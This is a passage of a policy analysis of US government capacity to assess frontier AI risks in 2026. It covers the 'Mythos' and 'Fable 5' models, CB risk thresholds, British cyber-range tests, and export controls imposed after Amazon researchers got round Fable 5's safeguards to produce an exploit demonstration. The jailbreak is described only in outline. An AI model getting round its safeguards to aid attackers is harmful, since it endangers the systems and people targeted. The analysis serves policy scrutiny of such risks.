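The first row covers about $38 million of equipment, according to the explanatory statement that Congress used to allocate the money (Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*). Coyle writes that the staff moved along with the functions and the funding, but DHS does not appear to have published how many moved and how many left.

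There is a reasonable argument for dividing the office. Customs officers already work at the border crossings where the radiation detectors are, and FEMA runs much of DHS's training, so a separate office duplicated some of their work. Coyle, who writes a blog on chemical security, regrets the loss of the office's influence but thinks these two moves make sense. CWMD's record was also mixed. During Trump's first term, the leaders of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee asked DHS about reports that it had quietly dismantled counterterrorism programmes, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. A later acting head, Gary Rasicot, said CWMD had lost its focus on assessing nuclear and radiological risks and was bringing that work back (Defense Daily's *After Lapse, DHS Office Renewing Focus On Nuke Detection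 Architecture*).

Callahan argued for keeping the office together in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* (The Hill), written when the closure was still only a report. She pointed out that CWMD cost less than 1 percent of the DHS budget, and argued that its value lay in relationships as well as equipment. Officials in Seattle had told her that BioWatch committees were the only place where the city's health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. This is an anecdote from the office's former head, but it describes a benefit that wouldn't appear in a budget. In *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026), she has since called for the government to rebuild its expertise as part of any collective action on AI.

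Her argument is weakest for border equipment and strongest for the study of AI. A detector keeps working after its owner changes, and customs officers would report it if it broke. Judging a model takes a chemist, a biologist and someone who understands AI working together. After the split, the chemist might be teaching firefighters at FEMA while the biologist develops sensors for the Science and Technology Directorate, and neither might have the time or the instructions to examine a new model. Rasicot's admission shows that specialist work can disappear in a reorganisation. But that reorganisation was the merger that created CWMD, so keeping specialists in one office doesn't guarantee their work will continue either.

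### Who else has the expertise?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the national laboratories have the strongest claim to this expertise. In February 2025 the Energy Department dismissed 300 to 350 probationary NNSA employees, according to press reports, though the department said it was fewer than 50. Within days NNSA reversed all but about 28 of the dismissals. They probably hurt morale and recruitment but had little lasting effect on the agency's size. Most weapons scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia work for the contractors that run those laboratories, so the federal dismissals did not apply to them.

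NNSA's partnership with Anthropic also shows how government experts can help a company without giving it secret weapons data. NNSA experts gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 percent accurate in early tests.

No single agency plays this role for biology. The Department of Health and Human Services has experts on dangerous pathogens at the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In March 2025 the department announced a plan to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, but little can be inferred from these totals about the few people who could assess a model's advice on biological weapons. The national laboratories also employ biologists and chemists, and some already work with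 DHS.

The DHS Science and Technology Directorate has made biosurveillance, the detection of biological threats, one of its top three priorities, according to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026). It plans to hire more people and add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It already tests about 16 detection technologies in the New York subway with state and local teams. This work could save lives after someone releases a pathogen, but a sensor can't show whether a model would help someone make one. The new scientists might be able to help answer that question if their managers gave them time.

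The Commerce Department set up the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024 to bring these experts together. Its first members included the Energy Department and ten national laboratories, the Pentagon, DHS and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce still existed in May 2026, but little public evidence shows how often it meets or what it has tested. CWMD's closure does not end DHS's membership, but DHS may now find it harder to decide whom to send.

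### Could the government check Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the Mythos 5 model, shows the kind of claim the government might need to check. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

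In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model could do this without reaching CB-2, because a government laboratory that already employs experts might work much faster with the model even if it could not do those experts' jobs. In September Anthropic reached the same verdict on the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty".

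Even the lower threshold is hard to judge. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons. The company gave the public version, Fable 5, stronger safeguards that block many questions about biology. If Anthropic overestimated the danger, some legitimate researchers lost a useful tool unnecessarily, but underestimating the danger of a later model could have far worse consequences.

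Some of Anthropic's tests for CB-2 measure related skills instead of weapons work. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and in another, it predicts which changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would still let the shell carry its genetic cargo. A good score shows skill in biology, but someone with knowledge of weapons has to judge how much of that skill would transfer to weapons work. Government experts could add the most to this judgement, because they can compare the tests with problems that real weapons programmes had to solve.

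Outsiders have tried to check the reasoning from public evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on tests involving people, which are slow and expensive to repeat. Outside reviewers can spot a weak argument, but they can't use classified evidence and would need Anthropic's permission to test the model without its safeguards. CAISSI can get that access, but it would need help from other agencies to run a large study.

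Specialists can also show that a danger is smaller than it appears. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) argues that the debate about unconventional weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios distort policy. If this is right, a government team could save money and avoid needless restrictions by showing that a model's frightening answer would not work in a laboratory.

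The government could probably check a claim about nuclear weapons on its own if the developer shared the model. With some effort, it could also check whether a model has reached CB-1, since the weapons are known and the national laboratories have people who understand them. For CB-2, it could at best offer a second opinion, because there is no simple test of whether a model can replace a rare expert. To get even that opinion quickly, an official would have to find the right chemists and biologists in several departments and persuade their managers to release them.

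## How did the government handle Anthropic's Mythos model?

Some federal agencies were using Mythos within two weeks of its announcement in April 2026, but CISA waited about two months for access. In June, the government made Anthropic take two models offline within two days of hearing about a weakness in a newer version. Staff shortages explain little of either event. CISA's delay probably had more to do with who controlled access, and a few senior officials chose the June suspension without an agreed standard for when a model is too dangerous.

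### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it first to 12 American technology and financial firms and then to about 40 more, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was to let these firms fix their own software before attackers had a similar model (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

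Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on puzzles that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. The model solved 73 percent of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a "cyber range", a simulated company network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it, and AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

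AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but it's uncertain how it would do against a well-defended one. The model also failed a second range, built around industrial equipment, after getting stuck in the office part of the network.

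That second limit no longer held by May. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had by then completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos's original result. Defenders with early access to Mythos therefore had a head start of weeks, and agencies lost part of it each week they waited.

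### When each agency got access

| Agency | When it learned of Mythos | When it got access |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Unclear | By 19 April |
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Its parent department, Commerce, knew by 7 April | Reportedly by 21 April |
| CISA | By 7 April | Around 10 June |
| Treasury | By 21 April | Unclear; it was still negotiating on 21 April |
| Other civilian agencies | Unclear | Unclear; many still lacked guidance in June |

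On the day Mythos launched, an Anthropic official said the company had been briefing CISA, the Commerce Department and others, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA still couldn't use the model.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic may not fully explain this. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to control autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. But Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) found that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos. The ban therefore didn't stop every agency, though the NSA may have found it easier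 to get an exception than a civilian agency would.

CISA also had little capacity to ask for one. Mythos came out during the DHS shutdown, when most of CISA's employees were on furlough, and the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. The staff shortage may explain some of the delay in April, but not why CISA waited almost six more weeks after the shutdown ended, since a handful of people could have started testing.

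By then CISA had largely lost control of the decision. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies, and the administration had spent a year moving influence over cyber policy from CISA to his office. Trump's view of CISA may also have played a part. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that he associates the agency with Chris Krebs, the director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. No public evidence connects that grievance to Mythos, so unclear authority is the safer explanation.

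CISA finally got full access to Mythos around 10 June. A week later it still had no clear guidance from the White House on how to use the model, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Officials had discussed letting CISA scan other agencies' networks for flaws. Meanwhile, technology chiefs across the government had heard so little from Cairncross's office that they were asking companies what Mythos could do, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). Only the White House could decide which agency should scan whose systems, so more staff at CISA wouldn't have solved the problem.

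CISA seems to have started scanning soon afterwards. In July CPO Magazine relayed anonymous reports that the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Mythos on government software and had already found a "large number" of flaws. If this is right, staffing will matter more, because someone has to confirm each flaw, repair it and check that the repair doesn't break anything. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, warned in June that AI is no "magic wand" for that work.

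### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Several technology executives had reportedly objected. According to the Brennan Center, his former AI adviser David Sacks helped persuade him to wait, and dropped his opposition once the government's testing period shrank from 90 days to 30. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) describes the signed order as narrower than the May version. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the signed order nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May, so officials may have made most of the changes within a day or so of the cancelled ceremony.

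The order asks developers to let the government rate their models' hacking ability and to share the most capable ones early, but they can decline both. Under the text published by the White House, the government would get 30 days of access before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Some accounts say the 30 days come before public release, which could be much later. Anthropic released Fable 5, its first public model of this kind, nine weeks after the first Glasswing partners got Mythos. On a similar schedule, the government would have a model about three months before the public did.

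Agencies had either 30 or 60 days to complete most of their tasks.

| Deadline | Responsible | Task | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Department of War; Committee on National Security Systems | Give priority to defending military and intelligence networks | Unclear |
| 2 July | CISA, consulting ONCD and others | Issue directives for civilian networks; expand AI-enabled defences; help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get tools | Directive yes, on 10 June; the rest unclear |
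| 2 July | Treasury, consulting ONCD, the NSA and CISA | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Unclear |
| 2 July | White House budget office, with ONCD and CISA | Look for existing grant money that could go to AI tools for finding flaws | Unclear |
| 1 August | OPM | Expand Tech Force hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Probably, through guidance it issued in July |
| 1 August | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, consulting ONCD, NIST and others | Create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers | Framework reportedly yes; benchmark unclear |

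CISA released its directive 22 days early, which suggests that it can still work quickly on federal networks when it has a clear order and the authority to carry it out. The directive was the easiest part of CISA's task to verify. Helping a rural hospital obtain and use an AI tool takes longer and depends on the regional and outreach staff that CISA has lost. Anthropic promised on 30 June to take part in the clearinghouse, which suggests that the company expected it to operate but doesn't show that it had opened.

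Bhakta was partly right to report in June that CISA was building a classified system to evaluate which AI models are powerful enough to warrant government scrutiny. The order gives the job to CISA, the NSA and the Treasury together, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA's director and others. The system covers only hacking, and scrutiny remains voluntary.

The order gives Commerce a minor role. Other agencies must consult it through the director of NIST when they design the benchmark and the framework, but the order does not mention CAISI, which has more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian office. The order also does not put ONCD in charge of any task, although agencies must consult or work with it on most of them.

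The order provides no money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency that lacks funds can justify doing less. The order's only staffing measure is to expand Tech Force hiring. CISA's own hiring plans began before the order. The only cost assigned to a particular department is that of publishing the order, which the Department of War must pay.

### How the government blocked Fable and Mythos

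Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders.

Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that his researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he brought it up during a call on an unrelated topic, and that officials then encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

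On the morning of 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to discuss the model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt it had "proof". In three calls that afternoon, officials urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He argued that the weakness was narrow. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to act, and a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Both models were offline by 10 pm.

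Lutnick's letter used export controls, the rules that restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The government treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export", so the requirement covered a French student in Boston as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut everyone off. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

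The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can impose such a requirement through an "is-informed" letter to a single company. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that, unlike licence applications, these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The government could therefore act quickly without declaring an emergency or writing a regulation, but it skipped a review that might have caught mistakes.

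The letter's legal basis may also be weak. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design the powers it relies on for a model that people use over the internet without receiving a copy, and earlier court rulings have treated published computer code as protected speech. No court appears to have ruled on the letter.

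Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) said that Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime. Ten days earlier, Trump's order had stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. The letter doesn't strictly conflict with that clause, because it relied on a different law and the order left existing powers unchanged. But the order gave developers little reason to expect the letter.

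Lutnick signed, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to Trump, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. A lack of staff is hard to blame, since at least half a dozen senior officials spent most of a day on the matter. They lacked a threshold for how serious a weakness has to be, because the deadline for the benchmark and the framework was still seven weeks away.

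Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI handled assessments for the department. His answer does not establish that CAISI recommended the controls. Its director at the time, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model, but Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decision.

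Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that CAISI later tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. Outsiders can't confirm this, because CAISI was no longer publishing its results on American models. In any case, the government had skilled testers with access to the model, but officials didn't have to wait for their advice.

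### Was the weakness dangerous?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and reports that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. It also reports that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from 2025.

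Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it made the right comparison, because a way around Fable's safeguards matters most if it gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Anyone with Amazon's report could also repeat most of the test, since these other models are publicly available. The officials' best reply is that on 12 June they couldn't rule out that the same trick, or a variation of it, would unlock Fable's more dangerous abilities, and a very large number of people already had access to the model.

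The decision may have had other causes too. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about Fable. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out, which would mean that Amazon's warning prompted controls that some officials already wanted.

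Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the controls. According to Fortune (2026), he said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had then reluctantly issued them. Senior officials called them a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern, which makes it hard to judge between these explanations.

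### How the suspension ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks reached an impasse. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles, who had helped bring about the suspension, then pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took a smaller part, which reduced friction.

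On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to American companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives their number as more than 100. The government let the version with fewer safeguards return first. That makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, since the government had approved these users.

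BIS withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that a technology ends up with the wrong people. Fable 5 came back the next day with an additional filter, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

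Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and provide computing power for their tests. Free computing would considerably help an office as small as CAISI, but it would come from a company that CAISI is supposed to assess.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs and how easily others could discover it. If the scale had existed on 12 June, Amodei and the officials could at least have discussed their disagreement in terms of specific criteria. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion, because it took an attacker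 little further than existing tools. But AI companies have a commercial interest in low scores, so it would be better if government testers did the scoring or at least checked it.

The administration also pressured other developers. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI complied without an export control letter, though it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

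### The argument over the order's design

The Brennan Center published its analysis of the order on 16 June, while both models were still offline. The center argued that a new testing process can't make up for the damage to the agencies that have to run it, and that the order doesn't specify how CISA or the NSA will get the people and resources they need. This is a fair reading of the order, and the criticism applies more to CISA than to the NSA, which escaped steep cuts.

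It also objects that the Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse, knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. This objection is weaker because the order has the NSA and CISA take part, so the Treasury doesn't have to do the technical work alone. It mainly needs to coordinate the agencies and keep companies involved, and Bessent was already leading the administration's response to Mythos. But if companies bring their most urgent flaws to the Treasury, it will need people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one.

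The Brennan Center asked what happens if the testers haven't finished after 30 days, or if the developer disagrees with them. The order doesn't specify, and on paper the developer can go ahead. The Center predicted that developers would hesitate to do so without the government's approval, and that influential figures such as Sacks might intervene on a company's behalf. It wants Congress to set testing standards and make clear who is in charge.

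The White House defends the voluntary design in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It repeats Trump's case for working closely with companies, which it contrasts with Biden's top-down rules, and adds that the government isn't in the business of "picking winners and losers". There is also a good practical case for a voluntary system. Anthropic had spent weeks helping officials develop the ideas behind the order, and a compulsory system might have turned companies that were helping into opponents. It would also have required the government to judge every important model on time, which it may not have had the staff to do.

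The suspension undermined that defence, because one company lost its best products for over two weeks under a rule that applied to nobody else. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process in the order. A developer that declines to share a model therefore risks action by BIS, a consequence the order doesn't mention.

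Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policies increasingly took the form of private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

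## Who is in charge of the federal response?

By late November 2026, Jay Clayton was in charge of most of the federal response. He was Director of National Intelligence, chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force and acting national cyber director. In each job he mainly coordinated agencies that other people ran. CISA, which did much of the practical work, still had no permanent director and no public role in the Force.

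### Why coordination is part of capacity

Agencies with good people can still fail if nobody puts together what they know. Congress created Clayton's intelligence post in 2004 because the 9/11 commission had found that intelligence agencies weren't sharing information. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where’s Congress?*, an essay by someone who helped write the 2004 law, gives the law some of the credit for the absence of another catastrophic attack, though that is hard to prove.

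Responsibility for AI is spread even more widely. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, which places experts in federal offices, covers six White House offices and ten other parts of the government. Trump's June order divided the work on hacking, and a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, did the same for military and intelligence agencies. Under the memorandum, the NSA helps companies protect their models from theft, the Energy Department supports plans for more computing power, and the Director of National Intelligence leads the tracking of foreign AI. Neither document gave a task to the Commerce Department's export control office, which took Fable and Mythos offline ten days after Trump signed the order.

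If the NSA learned that a new model could take over the controllers that run water pumps, someone would have to decide who warns the utilities, whether to ask the developer for a delay, whether to use export controls, and what to tell the public. If nobody did, two departments might make contradictory demands of the developer without either one warning the utilities.

The Biden administration hadn't fully settled who was in charge. It had three senior cyber officials: the national cyber director, the director of CISA and a deputy national security adviser. Axios' *Biden's three-headed cybersecurity team* (2022) reported that even industry executives who talked to all three regularly were still working out who did what. Most experts nonetheless thought the three had accomplished a lot. The officials had worked together before, and the trust between them probably made up for some of the confusion,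 but it would be lost when they left.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on social media on 4 October. It coordinates the government's AI work and its dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period for its work, so its report to Trump is due around 12 February 2027.

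The White House has released little about the Force, so most of what is publicly known about its charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will study AI risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and water, as well as biological threats. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. Such a requirement would be a notable change for an administration that rescinded Biden's reporting rules on its first day. Its report must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

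Clayton has three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of OPM. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

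None of the four leaders made a career in cybersecurity. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes them as two lawyers, a former Uber executive and a former venture capitalist. Clayton defended the team's "diverse skill sets" in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He has a point, since each vice chair controls something the government needs. Kupor, for example, runs the Tech Force, and under NSPM-11 his office must create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. But the four leaders still need technical advice from other people.

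It has turned first to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which will report to the Force on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. Sacks co-chairs the council, and its members in June included Marc Andreessen. Kupor used to help run Andreessen's investment firm. The council's members know the industry well, but some could gain or lose money from the accountability rules they recommend.

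The White House does not appear to have published a budget or staff list for the Force, and Trump has not said what powers it has. The Force probably relies on staff and money from its members' agencies. Bessent can direct the Treasury and Hegseth can direct the Pentagon, so the Force can get a lot done when its members agree. If they disagree, Clayton would need Trump or the chief of staff to decide.

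The Force may also be short-lived. According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, the chief of staff can extend its mandate after the 120 days or give its duties to another body. Susie Wiles was chief of staff when the Force began, but Stephen Miller has since replaced her. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Clayton has said the Force will look at what Congress might do, but he expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, as it did in finance.

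### Why was CISA left out?

*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the October announcement. Its absence was odd because the task force is supposed to work with infrastructure operators, which is one of CISA's main jobs.

The administration does not appear to have given a reason. Trump's resentment of CISA over the 2020 election may have played a part, and an acting director has little standing among cabinet members. The White House may also have wanted a group to write policy and seen no need for an agency that defends networks, although the NSA, which also defends networks, is represented on the Force, according to Notizie.it.

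No public evidence shows that CISA has since received a role of its own. The Force is supposed to coordinate with DHS, so CISA can contribute through its parent department. In MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, a White House official said that Clayton, as chair, had worked closely with ONCD, the White House science office, the National Security Council, the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon's research officials, but didn't mention CISA. CISA still has its duties under the June order, but the Force may plan a response to attacks on water companies without hearing from the federal staff who visit those companies.

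### Who leads each office?

| Post | Holder in late November 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Director of National Intelligence | Jay Clayton | Confirmed; sworn in on 3 August |
| Chair of the Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Chosen by Trump |
| National cyber director | Jay Clayton | Acting, until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies |
| Director of CISA | Nick Andersen | Acting |
| Director of the NSA | Joshua Rudd | Permanent |
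| Director of CAISSI | Arvind Raman | Acting; also runs NIST |

CISA has not had a confirmed director since January 2025. Andersen is the third person to lead it temporarily, after Bridget Bean and Madhu Gottumukkala. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, was still waiting for a Senate vote in February 2026, and his nomination was later withdrawn.

The next nominee, Palantir security executive Mike LoSapio, also faces opposition. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to hold up his nomination after his remarks about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Democrats also questioned him about the proposed cuts to CISA at his hearing on 19 November. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan told reporters that he had failed to make the case for more resources, Sabin reported, while CISA's spokesperson praised his technical expertise and experience. His chances of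 confirmation will probably get worse when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

The *2025 Annual Report* (2025) from CSC 2.0, the successor to a congressional commission on cyber policy, argues that deterring adversaries takes both strong partnerships with industry and "stable Senate-confirmed leaders". Confirmed leaders may also make partnerships easier, because a company may doubt that the next appointee will keep an acting director's promises. But confirmation doesn't guarantee stability. The Senate confirmed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director in the summer of 2025, and he held the job for about 15 months.

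The White House announced Sean Cairncross's departure on 19 November 2026, after a series of technology outages. Trump told reporters the next day, "I didn't think that person was good enough". A person close to Cairncross said he had resigned, according to Outlook India's *How Sean Cairncross Fell Out Of Favour With The Trump*. The outages were probably not the only reason he left, because Miller had reportedly started looking for a replacement in his first week as chief of staff.

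Cairncross, a former Republican Party official, had no formal background in cybersecurity, and senators questioned this before confirming him. He produced a national cyber strategy in March 2026 and helped write the June order, but some people around him thought his work on the order revealed gaps in his knowledge. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, adds that he sometimes clashed with colleagues and technology executives over how to oversee AI models. Some of that conflict was inherent in the job, because he was trying to increase oversight without creating burdensome rules.

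His chosen successor, Kirsten Davies, has much more relevant experience. She has been the Pentagon's chief information officer since December 2025 and used to run cybersecurity at Unilever. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reported that she would take over immediately. Four days later the White House said Trump would nominate her for the permanent job instead. Federal law generally bars nominees from serving as acting heads of the same office, so she couldn't fill it temporarily.

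Davies therefore advises ONCD while Clayton runs it. By late November the White House had said that Trump had nominated her, but on 23 November an official could not say when the Senate would receive the nomination.

### How large are Clayton's offices?

ONCD had "a few dozen staff" in June 2026, according to Horizon, and some of those who worked on AI had recently left. News reports agree that the office has shrunk since Trump returned, but no reliable before-and-after figures seem to be public. It has also recruited an experienced official from CISA, which added to the White House's expertise without adding to the government's as a whole. *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how CISA's head of infrastructure security moved to ONCD in June, which led to a series of reassignments within CISA.

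Clayton's intelligence office is larger but has also shrunk. It had about 2,000 people when Trump's second term began and little more than half that by summer 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. On 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on Clayton, acting director Bill Pulte announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). It's unclear how much of that reduction had already happened.

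Many of those who left returned to the agencies that had lent them. Trump and many Republicans argue that the office had grown far beyond what Congress intended, and the Bulwark essay, which is very critical of Pulte, also calls it bloated. But by June the cuts had reached one of the office's main coordination functions, according to *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* (DiMolfetta, 2026). About 20 people had also left or lost their jobs at the National Intelligence Council, which combines the views of all the spy agencies.

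### Whole of government, or a vacuum?

White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Sabin that the administration was "taking a whole-of-government approach" to cybersecurity. A senior official said that Clayton's intelligence and AI work overlaps with his new duties and that he intends to hand over to Davies once the Senate confirms her.

The overlap could be useful because Clayton now both sees the intelligence and leads the work with AI companies. Anthropic says the White House never raised its reported suspicions about Chinese use of Mythos during the June talks on Fable. Clayton could raise such a suspicion himself. He could also have shortened CISA's wait for Mythos, which depended more on a White House decision than on staff.

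One former official, however, told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". Another suggested that Clayton's appointment could concentrate more authority in the White House. Both can be true, because one person can gain power while the posts below him are empty or change hands.

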